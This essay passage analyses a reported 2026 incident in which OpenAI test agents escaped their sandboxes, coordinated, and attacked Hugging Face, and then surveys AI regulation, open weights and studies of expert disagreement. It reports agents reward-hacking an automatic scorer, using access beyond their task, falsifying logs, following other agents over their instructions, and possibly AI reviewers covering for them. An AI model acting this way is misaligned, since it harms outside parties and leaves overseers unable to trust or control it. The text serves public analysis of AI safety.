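According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that had no part in the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the agents accessed Hugging Face's systems and obtained some private data, but reports no effect on OpenAI's customers.

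Many of the agents had tasks they couldn't complete, and they looked for ways to cheat instead of giving up. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and that 93% of the exercises the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

LeCun told Forlini that the agents did as they were asked and that the sandboxes were to blame. Early reports gave this account some support. In July, Fortune (2026) described the agents as just completing a task and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

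METR's findings, published a month later, don't fit the first half of LeCun's account. Each agent had instructions to use one particular weakness in the target software and a warning that any other approach would fail. Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and unethical, but joined anyway. Of 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part.

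Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any exercise. But they thought the automatic scorer would also check how they had got it, so they were mainly looking for information that would help them fool the scorer. OpenAI's scorer didn't make that check, and the agents gained nothing from the attack.

Some agents did refuse. OpenAI quotes one that called the others' actions "clearly unethical" and declined to join. A second hesitated over running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent told it to.

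LeCun's description is therefore wrong about the instructions, though it is closer to the truth about training. OpenAI found that agents had cheated in increasingly elaborate ways during one of the training runs behind the main model, and that training had rewarded them for it. The agents pursued a high score, much as their training had taught them to, and ignored the limits people had put in words. LeCun described this weakness in 2025, when he said that a prompt gives an LLM only "a very weak specification" of its objective, and that remark explains the attack better than his 2026 comment does.

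OpenAI blamed both the agents' behaviour and its own missing safeguards. In its later tests, a model broke into other systems during these exercises over 100 times less often when it ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT. OpenAI also concluded that its current monitoring system, had it been running, would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. These results support LeCun's claim that the attack was preventable. But they come from a company with an interest in showing that its products are safe, and METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover the safeguards.

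METR's account has limits too. Its two investigators and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they would study and could remove confidential details. They couldn't run the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it. They left most of the reading of over a thousand very long records to AI agents, which made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. The agents doing the reading ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that they had covered for the others. A backup that shares a flaw with the main system may fail along with it, which is the same weakness that brought down the DC-10.

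### Whether anyone could have learned in time

The attack was survivable, and Hugging Face was able to cut off the agents' access.

The attack was less visible than an air crash. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. OpenAI was running the attackers, but its monitoring didn't flag unusual activity until 19 July, and it took another day to connect the activity to Hugging Face.

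The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, whereas an aircraft does not alter its flight recorder's data. About 7% of the records METR examined contained faked entries. The fakes it found were all small and easy to spot, though better ones would have been harder to find. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, stressed that the agents only rarely seemed to intend to deceive people. They were trying to fool the automatic scorer, but a person investigating an accident might have to rely on the same records.

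People partly understand why the agents misbehaved. The agents wrote out their reasoning, which gave investigators something like a cockpit voice recording, and OpenAI identified several habits that training had probably encouraged. But nobody can yet trace the behaviour to a particular part of the network, the way investigators traced the Comet crashes to fatigue around openings in the cabin. METR had already called for independent investigations into why agents misbehave and whether a developer's planned fix deals with the cause. It acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, The Decoder reported.

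The biggest failure was in correcting the problem. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed that an agent was leaving messages for others and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to one of the hacking tests, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out a shared internal service. The company closed the routes it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents had found new routes by the next day.

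Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on others. The airline that flew the Comet made a similar mistake in 1954, when it returned its fleet to service with a fix for the wrong fault. LeCun is right that weaker systems can give warning, but warnings help only if someone stops to investigate them.

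After the attack, which OpenAI called a "warning shot", the company paused some training and put more of its training and testing under automatic monitoring. After the most serious alerts, staff must now stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Aviation improved in the same way, so LeCun can fairly count OpenAI's response in his favour.

### Whether poor engineering helps LeCun's case

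If the sandboxes were the whole problem, the attack is little evidence of whether AI has dangerous goals. Any capable hacking tool might escape a badly built sandbox, and better sandboxes would solve the problem. The Breakthrough Journal takes a similar view and compares such tests to flights in which pilots push a prototype to its limits to find where it breaks. It argues that there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in AI products that companies have released with reasonable safeguards.

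Their comparison fits the purpose of the tests better than the damage. Test pilots agree to take the risk and usually fly where a crash won't hurt anyone else, but Hugging Face hadn't agreed to any risk.

If OpenAI and METR are right that training also went wrong, the attack is evidence for part of the argument about loss of control. Agents acquired an aim nobody meant to give them and sought access to other computers to achieve it. But they were trying to pass a test, not to gain lasting power over people. They also got in one another's way and spent days trying to defeat a check that didn't exist. This falls far short of disempowering humanity, although more capable agents might make fewer mistakes.

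On either reading, poor engineering supports LeCun's view only if AI companies learn from it as airlines did. OpenAI had weeks of warning and still resumed the tests too early. LeCun's own design would need people to write guardrails, check them and act on alarms, and those people would probably come from the AI industry.

"Horribly designed" may also be too harsh. OpenAI says it had tested this sandbox and the agents got out by combining flaws nobody knew about. If that is true, ordinary competence might not have been enough. The agents looked for another way out and found one, whereas metal fatigue doesn't adapt when engineers strengthen a window. Sandboxes will also get harder to build as agents become more capable, while the laws of physics that aircraft designers work with stay the same.

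### Regulators and safety cases

When LeCun compared AI to airliners in 2025, his interviewer, Nicholas Thompson of The Atlantic, pointed out that aviation is one of the most regulated industries while AI is hardly regulated. LeCun replied that AI for medical diagnosis or driver assistance also needs testing and official approval. He said chatbots don't, because the risk of major harm from them is small and "the world has not ended". By that reasoning, AI that can break into other companies' computers should need approval too. His later claim that AI could be safer than building jets also depended on proper safety standards, according to 박, and somebody has to set and enforce those.

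Some people inside the industry have since asked for more regulation. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and wrote that AI laboratories should run like nuclear plants. In September 2026, OpenAI asked for mandatory national safety requirements that depend on what a system can do. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, said the company would support state laws until Congress passed a national one.

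Such a requirement could take the form of a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Britain made oil companies write safety cases for offshore platforms after the 1988 Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer to show that the system is safe before using it, rather than on critics to show that it is dangerous.

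A developer could argue that an AI system is safe because it can't do serious harm, because outside controls would stop it, or because it wouldn't try. Before the tests in July, OpenAI couldn't have relied on the first argument, because it was testing how well the agents could hack. It had little basis for the third, since it had already seen agents reach the internet without permission. That left the second argument, which depended on the sandbox and the monitoring around it. Anyone who had to write down the case for safety would have seen how much depended on this one set of barriers, and after the problems in early July they would have had to explain why those barriers would now hold.

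The argument for safety would be much harder to write for a superintelligent system than for an aircraft. Aircraft engineers can defend a figure of one failure in a billion hours because they know how often valves and pumps fail, but nobody has such figures for the parts of a neural network. If a regulator demanded aviation's level of proof, developers might be unable to release anything very capable for years. Yudkowsky and Soares would welcome that delay, but LeCun opposes such slowdowns.

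A safety case can also become a mere paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had missed the danger. An official review found that the people responsible had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had been flying for more than 30 years.

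## Whether everyone who builds AI would build it safely

A safe AI design could exist for years while some people kept building dangerous systems. Regulators can ground an unsafe airliner because few companies build airliners and nobody can fly one in secret, but AI is easier to copy and hide. LeCun expects some people to build dangerous AI, but he thinks the damage will stay small because customers will reject unsafe products, well-meaning builders will have better AI than malicious ones, and open models will be more secure than closed ones.

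### Harm to customers and harm to everyone else

LeCun told TIME in 2024 that building an AI with a drive to dominate would be stupid, and added, "Nobody would buy it anyway." He is probably right about most customers. A firm won't keep paying for an AI agent that deletes company files, so developers have a strong reason to fix the faults their customers notice.

AI developers have less reason to prevent harm to people who aren't their customers. Drivers bought leaded petrol for half a century because it made engines run better, although the lead in the fumes damaged children's brains, and governments had to ban it. The attack on Hugging Face also hurt an outsider, while OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers.

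The threat of lawsuits gives companies a reason to build AI safely, but a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and removes a 0.1% chance of a disaster that would do $10 trillion of damage. On average it prevents $10 billion of damage, ten times what it costs. But if the company is worth $500 billion, the measure saves the company only $500 million on average. A company that cared only about profit wouldn't pay for the measure. These figures are invented, but the gap between the company's loss and everyone else's grows with the size of the disaster.

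Companies respond to more than sales. OpenAI paused some of its training after the attack, perhaps because it feared new laws or because its staff were alarmed. Such pressure works best after an accident that people can see and survive. It does little about customers who want a dangerous product, such as an army that wants to disable another country's power grid.

### Good AI against bad AI

LeCun expects good AI to stop bad AI the way police and armies stop violent people. TIME's interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have if AI were openly available. LeCun replied that many Americans own very powerful weapons, and that he thought guns were a much bigger danger to Americans than AI.

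His comparison works for harm that a society can survive. The United States survives tens of thousands of gun deaths a year, but no gun owner can kill most of the population. If one person with an AI could do that, the number of well-meaning people with AI would matter only if they could stop the attack or limit its effects in time.

In software, defenders can often keep up with attackers. Suppose a program has 20 security flaws, and attackers and defenders each have the same chance, p, of finding any one of them. Defenders fix what they find, so attackers can use an average of 20 × p × (1 − p) flaws. That is 1.8 flaws if p is 10%, 5 at 50%, 1.8 again at 90%, and 0.2 at 99%. Better AI on both sides therefore helps attackers at first, but helps defenders once p passes 50%. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, 2019) reaches a similar conclusion using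 more general models of conflict.

Having better AI than the attackers may not be enough to protect defenders. If defenders find 90% of the flaws and attackers find only 50%, the attackers can still find one that the defenders missed, and one may be all they need. Defenders also have to install their repairs. Microsoft fixed the flaw behind the WannaCry attack in March 2017, but the attack still disrupted hospitals across England two months later because many computers had not received the update. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is uncertain whether AI will help attackers or defenders more.

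LeCun's argument also assumes that the well-resourced companies building AI are competent, because he expects their good AI to take down bad AI. Yet in Seoul in October 2026, he again blamed the recent security incidents on these companies' lack of experience in cybersecurity, according to the Seoul Shinmun.

Defence is much slower in biology. Scientists in China published the genetic sequence of the coronavirus in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days. Trials and manufacturing took most of the year, and US regulators authorised the vaccine only in December. The World Health Organization estimated that at least 3 million people died of the disease in 2020. AI could shorten the design stage, but that stage took only days. If 100 people caught a new pathogen and infections doubled every five days, about 100 million people would have caught it after 100 days, unless something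 slowed the spread.

An attacker would still have to make the pathogen and release it, which takes skill and materials that software doesn't require. Governments can also prepare for diseases nobody has seen by buying masks, air filters and systems that detect outbreaks early. These defences don't need a smarter AI than the attacker's, but governments have to pay for them in advance.

### Models that anyone can download

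LeCun wants the best AI to be open, partly because, he argues, openness keeps bad actors behind. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the numbers that make up the trained network, run it on their own machines and change it. Fully open-source models also come with their code and training data.

His other main reason is political. In a speech at the United Nations, transcribed in Belshaw's *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026), LeCun said that leaving AI assistants to a handful of American and Chinese companies would endanger democracy and cultural diversity. He advises Project Tapestry, which The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026) describes as an attempt to train a large shared model without pooling everyone's data. Each country or company trains on its own data and sends the others only the changes to the model's parameters.

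He also expects open models to win commercially. He said that in the late 1990s anyone starting a website had to buy hardware and software from companies such as Sun Microsystems, and that free software such as Linux replaced most of it within a few years. He thinks the market prefers open platforms because they are cheaper and more secure.

The usual argument for the security of open systems is that outsiders can find faults the makers missed. In 2024 a Microsoft engineer noticed that logging in to a computer was taking half a second too long. Because he could read the code, he was able to trace the delay to a back door hidden in XZ Utils, a free program that many Linux systems use, before most of them had installed the affected version. But the attacker had planted the back door by spending about two years as a helpful volunteer on the same open project.

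Open weights are harder to inspect than open code, because nobody can read billions of numbers and spot the ones that make a model help with a bioweapon. Outside researchers can still run experiments on an open model that a company might not allow on a closed one, and they can publish what they find.

Fixes to open-weight models are also less effective, because people who have downloaded a faulty version can keep using it, whereas the company that runs a closed model can correct it for every user at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that developers can't recall open-weight models, that users can remove the safeguards more easily, and that misuse is harder to trace because it happens on private machines. It also says that these models have benefits, especially for researchers and organisations with little money.

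In early 2023, when LeCun worked at Meta, the company gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved. Within about a week somebody had posted them online, and Meta couldn't get every copy back. Later that year, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish removed most of the safety training from Llama 2, which Meta had released openly. They reported in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training* that they spent less than $200 and used a single graphics processor.

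LeCun's own design could have the same weakness. He wants guardrails that the machine can't change, but if the system were released openly, anyone who downloaded it could remove them. The guardrails in objective-driven AI are terms in a cost function, so an owner could delete the one about harming people and leave the planner otherwise intact.

LeCun's argument that bad actors will trail behind is also in tension with his argument for openness. If the best model is open, a terrorist can get it on the day it comes out. LeCun could reply that the terrorist has less money and fewer computers, so can run fewer copies. That matters more for a project that needs thousands of agents than for one that needs a single good answer about a virus.

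The attack on Hugging Face gives both sides some support. The attackers ran on closed models, so keeping the weights secret did not protect anyone. Hugging Face used an open model to defend itself. A company can run such a model during a break-in without sending sensitive records to a competitor or asking another company to allow requests that look like hacking. But OpenAI could shut down the main model behind the attack because it held the weights, which would not have been possible if thousands of strangers had copied the model.

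LeCun told TIME in 2023 that open models had existed for several years without the mass disinformation, cyberattacks or engineered pathogens that critics feared. He compared AI to the printing press, which also spread falsehoods but did far more good. His argument was reasonable evidence about the models of the time, but it is weaker evidence about models that can hack. LeCun also accepted that someone who fears an existential catastrophe would not weigh it against ordinary benefits. He called that fear a "big jump" and said the systems of 2023 posed no such risk. His case for openness therefore depends on his other premises about what AI will be able to do and how soon.

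### Regulating products and leaving research free

In a 2023 interview with the South Korean newspaper 중앙일보, *"AI에 인류멸종? 1초도 믿은 적 없다"…'딥러닝 아버지' 반기*, LeCun said that governments should regulate consumer products but not the technology itself. He thought delaying research would only make things worse, because researchers need to understand AI to make it safer. Asked about international rivalry, he accepted that sharing technology with Russia, China and North Korea carried a danger, but he proposed that every country open its AI for others to use freely, as with the internet.

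California's bill SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, went against this rule. It covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ calculations. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan and be able to shut down any copies they controlled. The state could have sued them if their failures led to mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage.

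Hinton and Bengio supported the bill. LeCun opposed it, arguing on X that holding developers liable for what other people did with their technology would stop them from releasing open models. On 24 September, he said that fears of existential risk had led some governments to adopt unproductive rules that "make AI more dangerous", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Yan Lecun, Co-Director of Global AI Frontier Lab*. Five days later, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He objected that it singled out large models regardless of their use, when small, specialised ones could be just as dangerous. In December, LeCun asked governments not to pass laws that made it risky to release open-source AI, ZDNet Korea reported.

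Rules about products work well when the danger comes from how somebody uses AI. A regulator can test a medical system on patients' records and require a doctor to check its results. But a general model has no single use to test, and a person planning an attack won't apply for approval.

The rule also doesn't cover dangers that arise before there is a product. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so rules on consumer products would not have applied. Laws against hacking might have applied, but they punish a break-in after it happens. LeCun thinks better sandboxes would have prevented the attack, but a government would have to regulate part of the research to require them.

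LeCun has a point about laws that demand control over released models. Two American politicians from opposing parties have introduced a "kill switch" bill in the House of Representatives. Newspim, a South Korean news site, reports that the bill would require developers to keep the ability to slow or stop their models, and let the government order a shutdown in an emergency. Such a switch works on a company's own servers but hardly at all on models people have downloaded. Unless the law made an exception for downloaded copies, as SB 1047 did, developers might comply by never releasing weights.

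### The proposals to slow down

By 2026, some heads of AI companies were saying publicly that they would like to go slower. At Davos in January, Demis Hassabis said a slightly slower pace might be good, and Dario Amodei agreed. But Amodei also thought it would be "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" for rivals to slow down together, according to a commentary in The Korea Times. In July, more than 1,100 people who work in AI signed a letter asking for international cooperation on the pace of development, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Over 1,100 AI Professionals Call for Regulating AI Development Pace*.

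The attack on Hugging Face changed Sam Altman's position. Financial News (2026) reported in September that he had long been sceptical of calls to slow AI development but now supported a slower pace, and that he had praised an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Three days later Amodei repeated his call at a conference in San Francisco, where the head of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips that AI companies use, gave the opposite advice: "Run as fast as you can." Slashdot reported both men's remarks in *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development*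 (2026).

박 reported that LeCun opposed the idea in Seoul the following month, partly because he expects progress to be gradual. LeCun had said in his UN speech that human-level AI would take much longer than two or three years. If he is right, slowing down LLMs would gain little useful time.

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay and asked Congress to act. According to a hostile column about the essay on the South Korean site OhmyNews, he wanted mandatory risk assessments, tests and resident evaluators, as well as a speed limit to stop AI from improving itself without human involvement.

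David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council of science advisers, answered that Anthropic's lobbyists wanted the law to cover any model that took at least 10²⁵ calculations to train. The most advanced models take about 10²⁷, a hundred times as many, so the law would also cover much smaller ones. Sacks thought a start-up that adapted an open model of that size would presumably have to meet every requirement. He is an opponent describing Anthropic's lobbying, but his objection is serious and resembles LeCun's complaint about SB 1047. Congress could deal with much of it by setting a higher threshold.

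A commentary on the National University of Singapore's website criticised an earlier Anthropic proposal for a pause because it didn't specify what would start the pause, what would end it or who would decide. Without such conditions, the commentary argued, a pause only postpones the problem. An agreement to pause would also be hard to check, since a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

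Countries that are behind in AI have little reason to join a slowdown. South Korea's deputy prime minister said his country could not talk about slowing down while it was still trying to catch up. 권 (2026), in *앞에선 AI속도조절 한목소리…뒤에선 'IPO·주도권' 복잡한 셈법*, thought the American proposals might remain a slogan because of the rivalry with China. LeCun has pointed out that many new Chinese models are open, according to TechCentral.ie, so American restrictions alone would not stop people from getting them.

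### When each policy would be better

A slowdown makes sense if dangerous AI would otherwise arrive before researchers know how to make it safe. Suppose AI capable of irreversible harm is eight years away and a safe design is ten. If every developer slowed down enough to delay dangerous AI by three years, the safe design would be ready a year before it. If only the careful companies slowed down and a careless one built the first dangerous system in nine years, the safe design would still be a year away.

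For a slowdown to help, the extra time also has to go into safety work. A broad slowdown would delay the newest models, which safety researchers often need to study, and the new kind of AI that LeCun would say is still missing. A limit on the largest training runs would avoid some of this delay, because his world models are still small.

LeCun's policy of openness and fast progress is better if people can recover from serious failures and learn from them, and if defenders can use new AI before attackers do much damage with it. It also looks better the more someone fears that a few companies or governments will use closed AI to keep power permanently, which would itself be an existential catastrophe.

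Governments don't have to choose one policy for every model. In July 2026, Amodei said Anthropic had never asked for a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good, according to NDTV. LeCun accepts safety standards and testing for products. Both could support openly releasing most models and still disagree about which are too dangerous and who should decide.

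A developer that holds a model back for a year keeps the option of publishing it, a step it can't undo. In software, waiting has a real downside, because a hospital might have used the model to find flaws in its systems. The argument for holding back is stronger in biology, where a year's head start would help defenders much less.

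## Studies of why experts disagree

Amodei and LeCun could agree on the same rule for open models and still disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is. A few researchers have studied the causes of such disagreements, looking at whether sceptics know the arguments for worrying, whether the two sides expect different things to happen soon, and whether they reason about the future differently.

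### Field's survey of 111 AI experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people who work on AI. Severin Field ran the survey during a summer fellowship in AI safety at Cambridge, and the fellowship paid for it. He emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% replied. Most of those he contacted had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and he added about 100 PhD students and 20 of his LinkedIn contacts. About 66% of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, most of whom came from the fellowship. Field defined AGI as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

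Field took transcripts of 42 earlier interviews with AI experts, used a language model to pull out their main objections to worrying about AI, and turned the top nine into survey statements. Respondents rated each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement (shortened) | Share who agreed | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
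| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs, now or later, may have welfare that matters | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
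| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The three groups gave similar answers about self-preservation, which LeCun and Russell argued about in 2019. They disagreed much more about whether people could switch off a badly behaved machine. The safety researchers' averages may be unreliable, however, because all nine are exact multiples of one-seventh, as they would be if only seven people had answered.

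Field found that the answers formed two clusters. People who thought future AIs would be tools without goals also tended to think that the risks were overstated and that people could always turn the machines off. He called this the "AI as controllable tool" view, and those who held it usually wanted AGI sooner. People with the "AI as uncontrollable agent" view expected AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe.

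These are clusters of beliefs, and a person can hold some from each. Since 77% of respondents said researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% said those risks were overstated, at least 20% must have agreed with both. LeCun fits the tool view only partly. He thinks people exaggerate the danger and can keep AI under control, but the machine he wants to build would have goals written by its engineers. He also rejects the idea that existing methods can produce AGI, and most academics in Field's survey seem to reject it too.

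### Whether sceptics don't know the arguments

Field also asked respondents how well they knew certain technical terms, and he suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. His main example is instrumental convergence, the thesis behind Russell's coffee robot. He writes in the abstract that only 21% of respondents had heard of it, but in the body of the paper 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 16% knew a little about it, so at least 37% had heard of it. The remaining 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name.

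People who knew the concept better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23. Differences in familiarity therefore account for about 5% (0.23 squared) of the variation in people's answers. With 111 respondents, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.05 to −0.40.

The few safety researchers alone could have produced most of this correlation. They know the term because it belongs to their field, and they strongly denied that the risks were overstated. If they averaged 3.5 on Field's 0-to-4 familiarity scale, everyone else averaged about 1.1, and answers had a typical spread, the correlation would be about −0.2 even if knowing the term didn't affect anyone else's views. Field's paper doesn't report the correlation without the safety researchers, which would test this.

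Nor does a correlation show what causes what. Learning about instrumental convergence might make people worry, or worried people might be the ones who read about it. And someone can know the idea without the name. Most respondents were unfamiliar with the term, yet 51% agreed that advanced AIs would develop drives for self-preservation, which is part of what it describes. (Similarly, 41% were unfamiliar with Markov random fields, a standard topic in machine learning, and few people would explain their views on AI by that.)

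In a small experiment within his study, Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short texts: an excerpt by Russell, an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy on dangerous technologies, a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a WIRED article that didn't mention existential risk. Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading. They became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. This is only weak evidence against the idea that sceptics just need to hear the argument, because only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per text, and each read for less than five minutes.

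Unfamiliarity is a poor explanation of LeCun's view. Field names him as someone who thinks the probability of catastrophe is effectively zero, but he had argued at length with Russell and Bengio about instrumental convergence six years before the survey came out. His replies may be wrong, but he clearly understood the argument that a coffee robot might disable its off switch. He might still know little of the later research, such as the theorem on power-seeking, although its limits would be as useful to him as its results.

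Other people know the arguments well and remain unpersuaded. Thorstad has published detailed objections. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel thought the classic case had received too little scrutiny given how much effort people had based on it, though he found some newer versions plausible. Unfamiliarity with the arguments may well explain why a typical NeurIPS author doesn't worry about AI, but it can't explain the disagreement among people who have spent years on the subject.

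### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute tested the same explanation more thoroughly, but with far fewer people. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an eight-week adversarial collaboration, in which opponents worked together in April and May 2023 to find out why they disagreed.

The team recruited 11 sceptics from its 2022 tournament, nine of them superforecasters and two specialists. All had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1%. The 11 concerned participants were safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended many of them.

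They were asked to estimate the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. The definition excluded a future in which people lived comfortably under the permanent control of machines.

The sceptics read a series of essays on AI risk and questioned specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Participants debated on an online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

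Hardly anyone changed their mind. The sceptics' median estimate went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three said they did so because of how governments and the public reacted to GPT-4, a reaction that would have happened without the study.

When the project ended, each side could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms the other side used. Rosenberg and colleagues regard this as moderate evidence that misunderstanding was not the main problem. It is stronger evidence than Field's, because these sceptics had spent about two working weeks on the question. But the team acknowledges that summarising an argument may not require a very deep understanding of it.

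### What would change their minds

Participants then looked for "cruxes", which in this study were questions about events, usually by 2030, whose answers would change people's risk estimates. Participants and organisers suggested about 250 ideas, and the organisers turned the best into forecasting questions. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how high they would put the risk if it happened. The table gives the median answers.

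| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance it happens | Concerned: risk if it does | Sceptics: chance it happens | Sceptics: risk if it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned side agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
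| Two major powers are at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Superforecasters expect technology that could kill everyone to exist by 2100 | 40% | 25% | 20% | 0.75% |

Solving alignment would nearly remove the concerned group's fears, but it wouldn't change the sceptics' views because they hadn't expected alignment to fail catastrophically. The sceptics would worry more if they learned of new ways to kill everyone, since one of their main reasons for optimism was that killing every human is very hard. Each side would also learn most if people like its own members changed their minds. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered would ignore it if alignment researchers changed theirs.

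The question expected to narrow the disagreement most was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would find that AI could copy itself, gain resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, a concerned participant and a sceptic began 22.7 percentage points apart. If testers found these abilities, the gap would grow to about 30 points, because the concerned participant would become much more worried and the sceptic hardly at all. If they didn't, it would shrink to about 19 points. The pair's combined estimate of the chance of a finding was about 22%, so their expected gap in 2030 was about 21.5 points (0.22 × 30 + 0.78 × 19). That is about 5% smaller than the original gap, mostly because the concerned participant would be reassured if testers didn't find the abilities.

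The arithmetic of small probabilities explains part of this result. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't expect it to rise much without contradicting themselves. If they saw a 20% chance of soon believing the risk was 1%, their estimate today would have to be at least 0.2%. Also, many of the answers were given in about ten minutes, and nobody had to consider what they would think if several of these events happened together.

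Some popular topics didn't matter to the median participant on either side, including US economic growth of 4% a year, a legal requirement to test AI before release, and at least four peer-reviewed demonstrations of instrumental convergence in AI models. The last result makes it seem less likely that shutdown and blackmail tests will settle the argument, although some participants complained that the question was vague about what would count as a demonstration.

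People can disagree about what even a clear event means. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that when asked to imagine a machine resisting shutdown, someone who expects AI to be dangerous will picture it defying a government, while a sceptic may picture something that only technically meets the definition. The attack on Hugging Face divided people in the same way, with LeCun seeing it as a case of bad sandboxes and OpenAI as a warning shot.

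### Slow change or a new species

The two groups agreed much more about the long term. Both thought there was about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work. They also gave similar odds, 40% among the concerned and 30% among the sceptics, that within 1,000 years AI would cause at least one of several terrible outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a severe fall in human wellbeing.

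The concerned group put most of the danger before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the next thousand years. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics thought many important tasks would remain that only people could do, and that machines would take much longer to master physical work than mental work. LeCun makes a similar point with his examples of an 8-year-old and a 17-year-old driver.

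The two groups based these dates on different ideas of what normally happens. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from how often humans wiped out other large mammals when they arrived on a new continent.

A concerned participant described how this affects the arithmetic. Sceptics treat survival as the default and list what would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. If there are five such steps, each with a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the risk is 0.5^5, or about 3%. People in the concerned group treat extinction as the default and list what would have to go right. If that list also has five steps at 50% each, the chance of survival is about 3% and the risk is about 97%. Both calculations are arithmetically correct and give each step the same probability. The two groups disagree about which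 outcome requires a long chain of events, and no forecasting question for 2030 tests that directly.

### Whether the better forecasters were more worried

A non-expert might try to choose between the groups by comparing their track records. In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reported on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by then.

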